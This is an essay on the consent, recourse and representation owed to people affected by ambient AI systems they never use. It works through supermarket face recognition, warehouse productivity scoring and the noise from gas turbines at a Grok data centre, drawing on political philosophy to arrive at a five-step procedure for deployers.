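# Consent and contestability for people affected by AI systems they never use

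## Ambient AI and the people who never use it

Ambient AI is artificial intelligence that affects people through a place, a workplace or a piece of infrastructure, without their operating it. Examples include a camera system that compares every face at a supermarket door with a list of suspected thieves, software that ranks warehouse staff by speed and, less obviously, a data centre whose generators keep nearby residents awake. The organisation that puts such a system into use is its deployer. Non-users are people who are affected by an AI system but neither operate it nor choose to have it serve them.

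The term "ambient AI" comes from "ambient intelligence", which Eli Zelkha and colleagues at Palo Alto Ventures coined in the late 1990s to describe surroundings full of electronics that detect people and adapt to them. In the early 2000s, an advisory group to the European Commission published a series of reports on the idea, and the Commission funded projects to test it. One project placed small wireless tags in everyday surroundings so that people's mobile devices could pick up information suited to the situation, and built an application for travellers at Oslo Airport.

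In that picture, the person in the room was always the user, and the sensors were there to make that person's life easier. Much of what companies have installed since also uses sensors in the surroundings and software that recognises people, with no keyboard, but it serves someone other than the people being sensed. A supermarket's cameras, for example, watch shoppers on the supermarket's behalf.

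### Who counts as a non-user

Researchers have no agreed term for people affected by AI systems they never use. Value-sensitive design, a method of building technology around human values, calls them "indirect stakeholders", which *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) describes as the large population that a system can affect even though they don't interact with it. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating AI harms, uses "passive stakeholders" for much the same group. In an example from *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026), a doctor consults an AI system about a dose of penicillin. The doctor, who interacts with the system and makes the decision, is the user, while the patient and the patient's caregivers, who live with the result, are stakeholders. The patient is a non-user, but the dosing tool is hardly ambient, because it reaches the patient through a doctor who can overrule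 it and whom the patient can question.

The group of people affected by AI systems they never use has no clear boundary. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) includes insurers and hospital administrators among those a medical AI system affects indirectly, and acknowledges that listing everyone can seem intractable.

Some non-users are also decision subjects, meaning identified individuals about whom a system makes or shapes a decision. In *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*, Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025) distinguish decision subjects from the decision makers who work alongside the system. A doctor may fight an AI recommendation on a patient's behalf, but they point out that decision makers in tenant screening, insurance claims or public surveillance have no incentive to do the same for decision subjects. By contrast, a family kept awake by the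 noise of a data centre has no decision to dispute, because no system has made one about them.

There is some evidence that non-users suffer a large share of the harm. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) sorted publicly reported incidents by who was harmed, and in most of them the victims had not directly or intentionally interacted with the system. The count includes only incidents that someone chose to report, and generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) is mostly not ambient. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a deployer can find the harm by asking its customers.

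### Four ways AI reaches people who do not use it

The most familiar way ambient AI reaches people who never use it is by sensing them in a place. Cameras or microphones pick up everyone who enters, and software checks the data against a watchlist or a model of suspicious movement, or counts the people present. Most people sensed this way never hear of it again, and only the few the software picks out become decision subjects.

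Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate work, or to discipline workers. Employees managed this way are decision subjects for their whole shift. Their employer also knows exactly who each of them is, while a shop usually does not know who its customers are.

People also depend on infrastructure that AI controls. For example, software may adjust a set of traffic lights minute by minute. Its objective (the quantity or set of instructions that an AI system is trained or told to pursue) might be to minimise the total delay to vehicles, which doesn't count people waiting to cross on foot. If the software lengthens the green phase for cars, pedestrians wait longer and will probably blame a slow light. Similarly, when software that balances an electricity grid has to cut power, the choice of objective determines which district loses it first, even though nobody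 there is a decision subject.

AI also affects people physically through the noise, exhaust, water use and power demand of the buildings where it runs. The system's output hardly matters here, since a data centre that trains a chatbot can make the same hum as one that designs medicines. People can be affected in several of these ways at once. A warehouse picker who lives near a data centre and buys food at a supermarket with face recognition is affected in three of the four ways on an ordinary day.

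### A shop, a warehouse and a town

Sainsbury's, a British supermarket chain, was using face recognition from the security company Facewatch in 55 stores by July 2026 and planned to install it in up to 150 more before Christmas, according to Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s ramps up facial recognition rollout to tackle shoplifting* (2026). The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, says the system scans faces in real time as people come in and raises an alert when it finds a "subject of interest". Staff then decide what to do. The retailer and its staff use the system because they want less theft and less abuse at the tills, but it affects everyone who enters the store.

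Nearly all the people whom ambient AI observes are irrelevant to its purpose. The best figures come from New Zealand, where the grocery company Foodstuffs North Island tried face recognition in 25 supermarkets for seven months of 2024. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) counted 225,972,004 face scans, including repeat scans of the same person, with 1,742 alerts and 1,208 confirmed matches, or about one confirmed match for every 187,000 scans. The system deleted 99.999% of the scans within a minute. Most shoppers lost only a moment's anonymity, but a few were harmed far more. Staff approached nine people whom they had mistaken for someone else, and asked two of them to leave, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

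A shopper can easily leave if another shop nearby does not scan faces, but there may not be one. New Zealand's privacy commissioner, quoted by RNZ (2025), counts supermarkets as an essential service. In Britain, alternatives are also becoming scarcer. The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch reported in *Tesco to use non-live facial recognition in over 3,000 shops* (2026) that Tesco will adopt face recognition across about 3,000 stores. A shopper who left Sainsbury's for Tesco over the cameras would still be subject to face recognition, though Tesco's is retrospective, searching recorded footage after the event instead of checking faces at the door.

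In a warehouse that scores its workers, each worker carries a handheld scanner that logs every item and the time since the last one. Software turns the log into a rate, compares it with a target, and flags the slowest workers to a supervisor or warns them directly. The workers are non-users of the scoring system, even though they hold the scanner all day, because they don't run the scoring. Managers read the scores, and the company sets the target. Workers have to keep up the pace, endure the physical strain and face any discipline that follows a slow week, even when the delay had a good reason that the scanner could not log, such as a blocked aisle. They can escape the scoring only by giving up the job, and if the other big employers nearby are also warehouses, the next job may come with the same scanner.

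Southaven, Mississippi, lies just across the state line from Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis where SpaceXAI trains its chatbot Grok. SpaceXAI is the AI arm that SpaceX formed after buying Elon Musk's company xAI. The grid could not supply enough electricity as soon as SpaceXAI wanted it, so the company installed portable gas turbines in Southaven. By July 2026 regulators had counted 69 of them, with a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts, enough for more than 1.4 million homes, according to Gaffney in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. The people who chat with Grok are elsewhere, as is the Pentagon, another user, which gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million.

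The neighbours are exposed to the turbines' exhaust and noise. Jason Haley, who can see a wall of the site from his backyard, told the public radio station WPLN News that he sleeps badly, feels a "pressure" indoors and has had ringing in his ears. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* that, on the Tennessee side, about 94% of the residents within five miles are Black. Ireland (2026) reports in *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* that a pollution lawsuit by the civil rights organisation NAACP is going ahead.

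The mayor advised homeowners to "consider selling," according to CBS News' *Mississippi homeowners blame a noisy data center plant for sleepless nights*. Taylor Logsdon, whom Gaffney interviewed, has a mortgage of about $500 a month, and her husband earns $21 an hour as a landscaper. She does not believe they could afford to move. Haley fears that the house he bought 20 years ago would no longer sell for enough. In Southaven, the noise that makes people want to leave also puts off buyers, so leaving gets harder as the noise gets worse. In the shop, how hard it is to leave does not depend on how badly the system behaves.

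### Consent, notice, recourse and representation

Arguments about these cases rely mostly on four words, and people often treat one as a substitute for another. An incident at a Sainsbury's in south London shows how the four differ.

In early 2026, staff at Sainsbury's Elephant and Castle store stopped Warren Rajah, a customer for about ten years, told him that the face recognition system had flagged him, and escorted him out. They also took his shopping, according to The Independent's *Sainsbury’s slammed after facial recognition error mistook customer for offender*. Retail Gazette's *Facial recognition* reports that when he asked why, staff directed him to a poster in the window and told him to contact Facewatch. To clear himself, he had to send Facewatch a photograph and a copy of his passport, according to Eastern Eye's *Sainsbury's wrongly ejects shopper over facial recognition error*.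 Facewatch replied that he was not in its database and referred him back to Sainsbury's for an explanation of the mistake. Sainsbury's apologised and offered him a £75 voucher.

Notice means telling affected people that a system operates, what it does and what they can do about it. The poster gave notice, at least of the cameras. Recourse is a way for an affected person to get a decision or harm reviewed, stopped, corrected or compensated. Rajah had none when he needed it. GB News' *Sainsbury's shopper wrongly kicked out of store* quotes his complaint that he had no "proper recourse to challenge" the staff. The apology and the voucher came afterwards. A shop could also offer recourse without notice, by putting up no sign but having a manager check every match against the person's face and documents before anyone has to leave.

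Consent is a free, informed and revocable permission that makes an otherwise wrongful act permissible. A patient's consent, for example, separates surgery from assault. Walking past a poster about face recognition to buy dinner hardly qualifies, since the shopper may not have read it and cannot withdraw permission and keep shopping. Theories of consent differ on how much pressure a person can be under and still choose freely. People can also consent and have no recourse. If a shop kept one entrance without cameras, and some customers freely signed up for face recognition at the other because it was quicker, they would have consented, but they might still have nobody to complain to if the system mistook one of them for a thief. Consent is more closely tied to notice, because it must be informed. The person has to learn about the system somehow, though a newspaper would do as well as the shop's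 own sign.

Representation means that affected people, or others who answer to them, share in decisions about a system. *Sainsbury’s pause live facial recognition in one shop following an error* (Big Brother Watch, 2026) reports that the company paused face recognition in its Dulwich shop in August 2026 after someone was wrongly flagged. The pause affected every customer of that shop, but none of them had a vote on it. Big Brother Watch campaigns against the cameras, but shoppers did not choose it and cannot dismiss it. A customers' council with power over who goes on the watchlist would be representation, but the shop could still have no sign at its entrance and give individuals no way to dispute a match.

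People can be heard without having a share in the decision. Hundreds of people came to a hearing in February to denounce the Southaven power plant, and the permitting board later approved it unanimously, according to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*. An impact assessment is a documented study, made before a system goes into use, of whom it may harm and how. If the deployer writes it alone, those people are not represented either. Participatory design comes closer, because the people a system will affect help build it and have some power over the result.

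An AI system and the procedures around it are contestable if, together, they let affected people challenge them and change the result. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025), following Marco Almada, lists two requirements: access to the information needed for a challenge, and an adequate channel for asking somebody to intervene. Rajah had little of this information, and the channel available led to the wrong company.

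By Sainsbury's account, the technology worked and staff in Elephant and Castle approached the wrong man. A solely automated decision is one made with no meaningful human involvement, as if the shop's doors had locked by themselves on an alert. In this case, staff decided whom to approach after the alert.

### Why accepting the terms does not reach them

People usually consent to software by clicking a button below a page of terms. Few read the terms, and the consent is weak even for users, but parts of the arrangement work. The person can stop before the system starts, and an account ties the agreement to one individual. The person also wants the product, and refusing usually means only doing without it.

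A careful customer can read the poster about a shop's facial recognition before going in, but the shop has nowhere to record a refusal. A refusal would also be awkward to honour, because the cameras would first have to recognise the objector's face to leave it out of the matching.

Warehouse workers do have something to sign, either an employment contract or a monitoring policy that comes with it. But refusing is harder for them than for someone who declines a photo app and loses only the app, because a picker who declines the scanner loses their wages.

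There is no consent document in Southaven. Grok's users accept its terms, but they cannot consent for Taylor Logsdon. Asking her directly would not help much, because the whole street hears the same turbine noise whether or not each neighbour agrees to it.

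## Deciding what is owed when consent cannot be obtained

Philosophers and lawyers broadly agree that consent must be free, informed and revocable, and that people need a reasonable alternative to giving it. In *Murky Consent*, the American privacy law scholar Solove (2024) adds that people must be able to weigh the likely benefits and drawbacks. He thinks they can rarely do this with personal data, because even experts cannot fully understand what an algorithm will do with it.

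Consent fails differently in each of the three cases. Shoppers can withdraw by walking out, and where a system deletes unmatched scans within a minute, as the one in New Zealand did, there is little left to withdraw from. But they know very little about the system, since a poster can tell them that there are cameras but hardly how often a match is wrong or who decides which faces go on the watchlist. After a week, warehouse pickers probably know more about what the scanner records than the managers who bought it, but they cannot refuse it and keep the job. In Southaven, every condition for consent fails. Stanciuc reported that the company had at one point admitted to only half of its turbines, so neighbours could not even be sure how many there were.

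Individual consent is possible only where the deployer can exempt people who refuse, so it can repair only some of these failures. A shop can open an entrance without cameras. A warehouse can let pickers opt out of scoring and guarantee them the same pay and hours, although some will doubt the guarantee. The deployer in Southaven cannot exempt anyone, because every house on the street gets the same noise.

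### Why staying is not agreeing

Deployers sometimes argue that people consent by staying. John Locke made the same argument about governments in the seventeenth century, claiming that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there or merely travels on its roads tacitly consents to its rule. Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave. He compared the peasant to a man carried aboard a ship asleep, who does not consent to the captain's rule by staying on board when his only way off is to jump into the ocean.

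Hume called consent the "best and most sacred" foundation of government, but thought it so rare that government must also have some other foundation. He said the people who come closest to consenting tacitly are foreigners who settle in a country already knowing its ruler and laws. In Southaven, Jason Haley bought his house 20 years ago, long before the turbines, so he is in the position of the man on the ship. Someone who moves in next door next year, having heard the noise and paid less because of it, is more like Hume's foreigner.

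Silence can be real consent, as Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, shows with a company chairman who proposes moving a meeting and asks for objections. If nobody speaks, the board has agreed. Simmons sets five conditions for this:

1. People know that their consent is at issue.
2. They have a reasonable period in which to object, and know how to do it.
3. They know when that period ends.
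4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting does not cost them dearly.

A chairman who asked objectors to signal by lopping off an arm would learn nothing from the silence that followed.

The supermarket fails the first three conditions, since nobody at the door invites objections or treats the moment as a decision. A warehouse could meet those three with a clear policy and a deadline for signing it, and still fail the fifth. Joseph Raz, another philosopher of consent, required less in one respect, because he didn't think people had to act for the purpose of consenting. On the definition quoted in *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent*, people consent by doing something they believe will change what others may do, if observers would understand it that way. Someone who enters a park past a list of rules, for example, usually just wants to enjoy the park. By Raz's standard,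 a prominent sign might secure consent from shoppers who read it and believe that walking in gives the store permission, provided they have somewhere else to shop.

The philosopher Joseph Tussman thought that critics gave too much weight to the difficulty of leaving, because a choice can be voluntary even when the alternative is unpleasant. Simmons answered that the things people value most, such as home, family and friends, are often tied to a place, so people cannot take them along when they leave. This answer is strong for people in Southaven but weak for a shopper who has another supermarket across the road. In the shop, tacit consent fails mainly because nobody offers shoppers a choice, and the owner could offer one.

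Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, tries to defend tacit consent by defining it as the absence of active dissent, without reference to residence. SpaceXAI could hardly claim consent under that definition, since hundreds of people went to a hearing to object.

Simmons also distinguishes consent from acts that have similar effects. A player who joins a baseball game may have to accept the umpire's decisions without having agreed to, because it is unfair to enjoy the game and ignore its rules. A retailer who says that shoppers accept the cameras because they benefit from less theft is making this kind of argument about fairness, rather than one about consent. The argument may be a good one, but the retailer has to show that shoppers do benefit and that the burdens fall fairly, and cannot infer either from shoppers' silence.

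### One person's consent, another person's exposure

Even perfect consent covers only the person who gives it. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, describe how the American retailer Target learned to predict pregnancy. Its analysts identified what was distinctive in the shopping of the few customers who had signed up for its baby shower registry, then searched everyone else's purchases for the same pattern. A customer who had told Target nothing could still end up on the list of women it thought were pregnant. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority". Refusing consent protects people less as those who do consent become a more representative sample.

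The same could happen in a warehouse. Suppose 20 of 200 pickers volunteer to wear wrist sensors, and the employer learns from the sensor data which small pauses come before a slow week. It can then look for those pauses in the ordinary scanner logs of the other 180. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, concludes that people who consent have no moral authority to impose the resulting burdens on others.

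Solove had already set out other limits of consent in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013). Too many organisations collect data for anyone to deal with each one separately. Much of the harm comes from combining pieces of data that were harmless on their own, and people cannot weigh the risks and benefits of a use that nobody has thought of yet. Solove would still keep consent, since some people gladly trade their data for a discount and banning such trades would overrule them. Solove's later proposal, "murky consent", treats most privacy consent as a weak licence that regulators can cancel. The organisation holding the licence must obtain consent appropriately, respect people's reasonable expectations, be loyal to them and avoid unreasonable risks.

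Barocas and Nissenbaum take their model from medicine, where patients are asked for consent only after experts have judged that the treatment or trial is worth its risks, and where there are some things no doctor may ask a patient to accept. With personal data, consent has usually been the only check. If deployers followed the medical model, they would have to justify a system before asking anyone to accept it, and would still have to justify it where asking is impossible. There are several accounts of what would count as a justification.

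### What nobody could reasonably reject

One substitute for consent is hypothetical consent, in which the deployer works out what people would have said if it had asked. Surgeons do this for unconscious patients, whom they cannot ask and whose good they are acting for. A shop, however, could ask people, and it acts largely for its own good. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Even if Warren Rajah would have agreed to Sainsbury's cameras, that would be a fact about his attitudes, and he still did not agree.

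T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) avoids this objection because it does not depend on predicting anyone's agreement. For Scanlon, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for living together. The test compares the strongest complaint any one person would have against a general rule permitting the act with the strongest complaint any one person would have against a rule forbidding it. Small complaints from many people are not added together. In Scanlon's example, a man is trapped under equipment in a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks the station must interrupt it, however many millions are watching, because no single viewer loses anything comparable.

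In Southaven, then, the number of people who use Grok would not matter much. The comparison is between Haley's lost sleep and ringing ears and what one user, or the company, would lose by waiting for the grid. A rule that lets companies generate power beside homes whenever the grid is slower than they would like looks easy to reject. That judgement could change if a patient's life depended on something the data centre ran, or if quieter equipment removed most of the harm.

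Rare mistakes are harder to judge, and Scanlon's followers disagree about them. Before the New Zealand trial, each shopper faced a tiny chance of embarrassment in return for a somewhat safer shop, and few could reasonably have objected. Afterwards, someone staff had mistakenly ejected in front of neighbours had a much larger complaint than anyone on the other side. Philosophers who judge the risk in advance will permit more than those who judge the harm once it has happened. On either view, a rule that lets staff eject people without checking the match is hard to defend, because checking takes so little effort.

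A more practical worry is that Scanlon's test does not specify who should apply it. The deployer may end up judging its own system, and would probably find it reasonable.

### Fair risks and payment

Drivers do not ask permission from everyone they put at risk, and most people do not think this wrongs them. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that exposing people to a risk is acceptable if it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Driving fits this description because drivers endanger one another and nearly everyone gains from being able to travel. Southaven's residents impose no comparable risk on SpaceXAI or on the people who chat with Grok. The residents may gain some local tax revenue, but the company would have to show that this is enough.

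Payment can give affected people a benefit they would otherwise lack. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), New York's highest court considered a cement plant near Albany whose dust and vibration damaged its neighbours' property. The plant had cost more than $45 million, and the trial court had put the neighbours' total permanent losses at $185,000. The court let the plant keep operating if the company paid the neighbours for those losses. Judge Matthew Jasen dissented, arguing that this allowed a company to go on harming its neighbours for a fee.

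Jasen's objection is serious, because a company that can always pay has no need to persuade anyone. Defenders of compensation can reply that payment should supplement limits on the harm and cover only losses that money can replace. A payment could make up for the value Haley fears his house has lost, but it could not restore his hearing. Someone other than the deployer also has to set the amount. Sainsbury's itself chose the £75 it offered Rajah, and nothing suggests that it based the sum on what had happened to him.

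### A say for the affected or for the subjected

Another approach is to give people a share in the decision. Under a maxim of Roman law, what touches all must be approved by all. Democratic theorists have turned this into the all-affected principle, under which everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it.

Taken literally, the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it has no limit. Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that nobody can list the people a decision affects before knowing what the decision will be, and that the decision depends on who takes part. When a council chooses a site for a data centre, for example, the people affected are those who live near the chosen site. The only consistent solution is to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which means giving almost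 everybody a vote on almost everything. Robert Nozick objected on different grounds that when several people want to marry the same person, that person's choice affects them all deeply but gives them no right to vote on it.

Warren (2024), in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, answers both by counting only essential interests, which are those people need to develop their abilities and govern their own lives. The more a decision affects these interests, the stronger a person's claim to a say in it. Rejected suitors have no claim, because overriding someone's choice of spouse would attack the very interest that the principle protects. A say can be a vote, legal standing, a seat in a negotiation or an advocacy group that speaks for the people concerned. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, consider giving more weight to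 the votes of people with more at stake. According to *The All-Affected Principle and the Question of Asymmetry*, people who gain also count. In a supermarket, they include checkout staff whom customers have threatened.

The all-subjected principle is narrower because it gives a say only to people bound by the law in question. If exhaust from the Southaven turbines drifts across the state line into Memphis, it affects families there, but Mississippi's permitting board has no authority over them, so under this principle they would have no claim to a say in its decision. A picker has a stronger claim, at least by analogy, because an employer that disciplines workers for missing a target is doing something like making law.

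Even if only people subject to the law get a say, the group can be large. In Goodin's chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), the examples include laws against terrorism and counterfeiting, which states apply to foreigners anywhere in the world. In *Enfranchising all subjected* (2024), Goodin and Arrhenius suggest treating subjection as one way of being affected. That seems right for ambient AI, since a principle that ignores pollution leaves out one of the technology's main harms. But somebody then has to decide which effects are essential. Waiting an extra minute at a crossing is not an essential effect for most people, but it may be for someone who misses their only bus as a result.

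### Power that nobody checks

Even if a warehouse's scoring software were accurate, its managers were kind, and nobody had ever lost a shift unfairly, philosophers in the civic republican tradition would still see a wrong. Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) defines freedom as the absence of domination, and domination as the power to interfere in someone's choices at will. In an old example, a slave with a gentle master is dominated even if the master never interferes, because the slave lives by his permission. Warehouse pickers whose good treatment depends on a manager's temperament are in a milder version of the same position.

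Critics doubt that anyone could be free in this sense. Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, argues that nobody can eliminate the mere possibility of interference and that it would be undesirable to try. On this view, liberty depends on the risk of wrongful interference. Republicans can answer that they object to uncontrolled power, and that power can be controlled. For example, a manager who must justify each warning to an independent panel can still issue warnings, but not at will.

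Lazar still ends up close to the republicans, but argues from equality. Power over people sets them below whoever holds it and limits their ability to govern themselves together, even if it is used well. In Lazar's words, "you still have good reason to overthrow" a wise and benign dictator "just because he's a dictator". So what the power is for, how its holder uses it and who holds it all need to be justified. Lazar (2024), in *Lecture I*, counts face recognition on CCTV and software that monitors warehouse workers among the systems through which some people now exercise power over others, and argues that weighing costs against benefits cannot justify governing power. Facebook's Oversight Board, for instance, often reaches reasonable decisions by careful procedures, but in Lazar's view it lacks the authority to govern because Facebook set it up unilaterally. A retailer's own ethics panel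 would have the same weakness.

For high-stakes power over a community, Lazar adds a requirement of publicity, which means that a reasonably competent member of the community must be able to find out whether the power is legitimate. In one of Lazar's examples, a town picks 100 litter constables by secret lottery and keeps no record of it. The next day, none of them can prove their authority, and Lazar concludes that they have none. People need to know what rules a model applies, on what evidence, how reliably, and who is responsible for it, but publicity does not require publishing the model's mathematics.

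One objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation, since most patients would choose a drug that works over one that doctors understand. Lazar replies that medicine has three safeguards: trials can test the drug, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same result. A supermarket can run something like a trial by counting its false matches, but a flagged shopper and the shop's security company hardly want the same result. Thieves could also exploit a full public account of how matching works, so Lazar would allow the shop to explain itself to the public's representatives instead, which in practice might mean a regulator.

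Lazar's questions fit Southaven less well because a turbine doesn't enforce rules on anyone. They do apply to the permitting board, which does enforce rules, but the noise itself is easier to judge as an unfair risk.

### The case against asking

There is a strong case that all this is too demanding. People routinely affect one another without permission. A bakery wakes the street at four in the morning, a new shop takes an old one's customers, and every extra car makes the road a little more dangerous. If each affected person had a veto, one resident could deny a whole district traffic lights that get ambulances through faster, or demand money to allow them.

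Blocking a system also affects people who never agreed to the block. Without the cameras, for example, shop workers may face more abuse. Shop owners are entitled to set terms for entry, much as a host may ask guests to take off their shoes. Voters have also already chosen legislatures, councils and regulators to settle such disputes. Extra panels and consultations give people with time for meetings a second say, and the delay harms people who would have benefited from the system. Even critics of algorithmic power accept part of this argument. Lazar argues that people gain too much from these systems to give them up, and that well-governed algorithmic power can protect the weak from the strong.

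The argument against a universal veto succeeds, so individual consent should not be required for every effect, and none of Scanlon, Hansson, Warren or Lazar requires it. The argument from ordinary life is weaker than it looks, because bakeries and drivers are subject to restrictions on opening hours, speed limits, licences and compulsory insurance. People tolerate effects they never agreed to partly because such rules limit those effects. Elections carry real weight where a legislature has considered the kind of system in question, but much less where the deployer acted first, as in Southaven, where turbines were running without permits. The shop owner's right to set terms is strongest when customers can easily go elsewhere.

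### A procedure for deciding

A deployer, or someone checking its work, can use these arguments by following five steps in order. More than one duty may apply, but a deployer that has to stop at the first step does not need the other steps.

1. **Rule out what nobody should have to bear.** If the system could do someone grave harm that nobody can reverse, the answer is prohibition, at least in its present form, unless going without it would leave some other person facing harm as grave. Scanlon's comparison of individual complaints supports this. People who add up benefits would disagree, since enough small gains could then outweigh one ruined life. So would those who think an informed adult may accept any risk, though their argument does not help where the neighbours have to share it.

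2. **Ask for consent where people can refuse.** If the effect is more than trivial, and the deployer can spare those who say no without their losing anything they need, it should ask. It should also consider whether it could create that option. Hume and Simmons give the reason: consent is the best justification when it is real. Solove would still treat most of the resulting agreements as weak, and hold the deployer to duties of loyalty and care. Defenders of the owner's right to set terms would settle for a sign.

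3. **Give recourse to anyone the system singles out.** The harder an action is to undo, the earlier the review has to come. Someone should check a match before staff eject a customer, and a warning before it costs a picker a shift. A wrong entry that has not yet led to anything can wait for a prompt correction afterwards. Republicans want this because it puts the powerful under control, and Lazar because due process is part of legitimacy. They differ over freedom, and Lazar also thinks that explanations are due mainly to the political community, while other philosophers put the individual first. A deployer can satisfy both by publishing its rules and giving each person the reasons in their own case.

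4. **Share the decision where the effect is serious and people cannot avoid it.** Representation should grow with what people stand to lose, and should include some power to change or stop the system. Compensation can cover the losses that remain, if money can replace them. Warren's version of the all-affected principle supports this step, and so does Lazar's demand for proper authority. Under the all-subjected principle, people across a state line would drop out. Someone who relies on Hansson might accept a fair scheme of benefits and payments without any seat at the table, which a republican would refuse.

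5. **Give notice in every case, in proportion to the effect.** Without it people cannot object, appeal or organise. Publicity is the main support here. The opposing view has some force for trivial effects, where an entry in a public register may do as well as a sign on every pole.

"Grave", "serious" and "trivial" are judgements, and a deployer has an incentive to make them in its own favour. It should write them down with reasons before it buys the system, and have someone outside the organisation review them. Employment law may also restrict the use of consent at work. The table gives provisional results for the cases so far and includes the earlier traffic lights example as a mild case for comparison.

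| Case | Severity | Can people avoid it? | Can anyone undo it? | Singled out? | What the deployer owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition, other shops nearby | Low for most, high for a wrong match | Yes, at small cost | Ejection only in part | A few | Notice, a check before ejection, consent if it can offer a camera-free entrance |
| Face recognition in the only supermarket | As above | No | As above | A few | Notice, a check before ejection, representation |
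| Productivity scoring | Moderate to high | Only by leaving the job | A warning yes, lost wages partly | Everyone | Notice, review before discipline, representation |
| Turbines beside homes | High | Only by moving | Noise can stop, lasting illness cannot | No | Notice, representation, limits and compensation; prohibition if lasting illness is likely |
| Adaptive traffic lights | Usually low | Hardly | Yes | No | Public notice and a way to report problems |

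The two supermarket rows can describe the same cameras and software. Sainsbury's might install face recognition in a town where shoppers can easily go to Tesco instead, and so owe them no share in the decision. If Tesco then adopts it too, shoppers may have no other supermarket to use, and Sainsbury's would owe them more than before, even though it has changed nothing in its own shop.

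## Finding everyone a system affects

Each step of that procedure relies on a list of the people a system affects. A deployer cannot offer a camera-free entrance to people it has never thought of, or weigh their complaints. The people missing from the list tend to be those with no account, contract or payslip that would bring them to the deployer's attention. The best time to draw up the list is before buying the system, when the deployer can still change the design or drop the idea.

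### Four trails out of the system

A system affects people through the data it takes in, the outputs it produces, the physical effects of running it, and what people or other machines do as a result. The deployer traces each of these four paths and asks who is affected at every step.

A supermarket's face recognition system uses data from every shopper, as well as from delivery drivers, children and the people whose photographs make up the watchlist. Its output affects the person an alert concerns and whoever has to act on it, such as a guard who may have to confront a violent stranger. In other settings, physical effects matter more. A pedestrian at an AI-controlled crossing may supply no data and receive no output, but still have to wait longer to cross.

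People affected by how staff act on a system's output are easy to overlook. By Sainsbury's account, the alert that led staff to eject Warren Rajah was for someone else. An assessor would identify people in Rajah's position only by asking what staff will do after an alert and how they might get it wrong.

For each group, the deployer records the worst likely effect, roughly how many people are in the group, and how to reach them. The worst effect matters more than the typical one because recourse is for people who get bad outcomes. How people can be reached determines which duties are practical. An employer can write to its pickers, for example, but a shop may have a face on its watchlist with no name or address. Part of the supermarket's record might look like this.

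| Trail | Who is there | Worst likely effect | Rough number | How to reach them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Everyone who walks in | Loss of anonymity | Thousands a day | Sign at the door, local press |
| Data | People on the watchlist | Exclusion from the shop | Tens or hundreds | Perhaps only when they return |
| Outputs | Staff who receive alerts | A violent confrontation | A few per shift | Directly |
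| Physical effects | Nobody, unless an alert locks a gate | Being shut in | A few | On the spot |
| Downstream acts | Shoppers whom staff mistake for a match | Public ejection, perhaps a call to the police | A few a year | In person, before anyone acts |
| Downstream acts | People who stay away because of the cameras | Losing the nearest food shop | Unknown | Through local groups |

People who stay away leave no trace in the shop's own records. To find them, somebody has to go outside and ask.

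Philosophers disagree about who counts as affected, but a deployer can stop adding groups once adding another would not change what it does. It should revisit the list when something outside the system changes, such as when the last supermarket in town without cameras installs them. A simple way to check the list is to spend a day at the site, including the night shift, and compare the people there with the groups listed.

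### Lists that stop too soon

Many organisations start from their customers because they already have their names. For ambient AI, this can miss nearly everyone the system affects. Facewatch's customers are retailers, so a survey of its customers would not include shoppers. A retailer could survey its loyalty card holders, but that would leave out people who pay cash or come in with a friend, and anyone staff have already thrown out.

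Some lists of affected people include only those at the site. An assessment of Colossus 2 that covered only the data centre's site in Memphis would leave out everyone who lives beside its turbines in Southaven. Data, like exhaust, can affect people beyond the site. If a company pilots a system in one warehouse and uses the scanner logs to set targets in another, it affects pickers who never took part in the pilot.

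A list of affected groups may be incomplete if every group on it has a commercial relationship with the deployer, or if they all live or work at the same address.

### Twenty-eight people or a hundred thousand

Even when the list includes the right groups, the numbers depend on what the deployer counts. Suppose cameras outside a railway station scan 100,000 passers-by in a day, 20 of whom are on a watchlist. The system detects 90% of the people on the watchlist and raises a false alert for 0.01% of everyone else.

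- Correct alerts: 20 × 0.90 = 18
- False alerts: 99,980 × 0.0001 ≈ 10
- People on the watchlist who pass undetected: 2

The system scanned 100,000 people, but a count of decisions includes only 28 of them, so a deployer that reports only that count understates the system's reach. The 28 need someone to check the match before staff stop them, and a way to complain afterwards. All 100,000 need notice, and the deployer has to justify scanning them even though it will never learn who most of them are.

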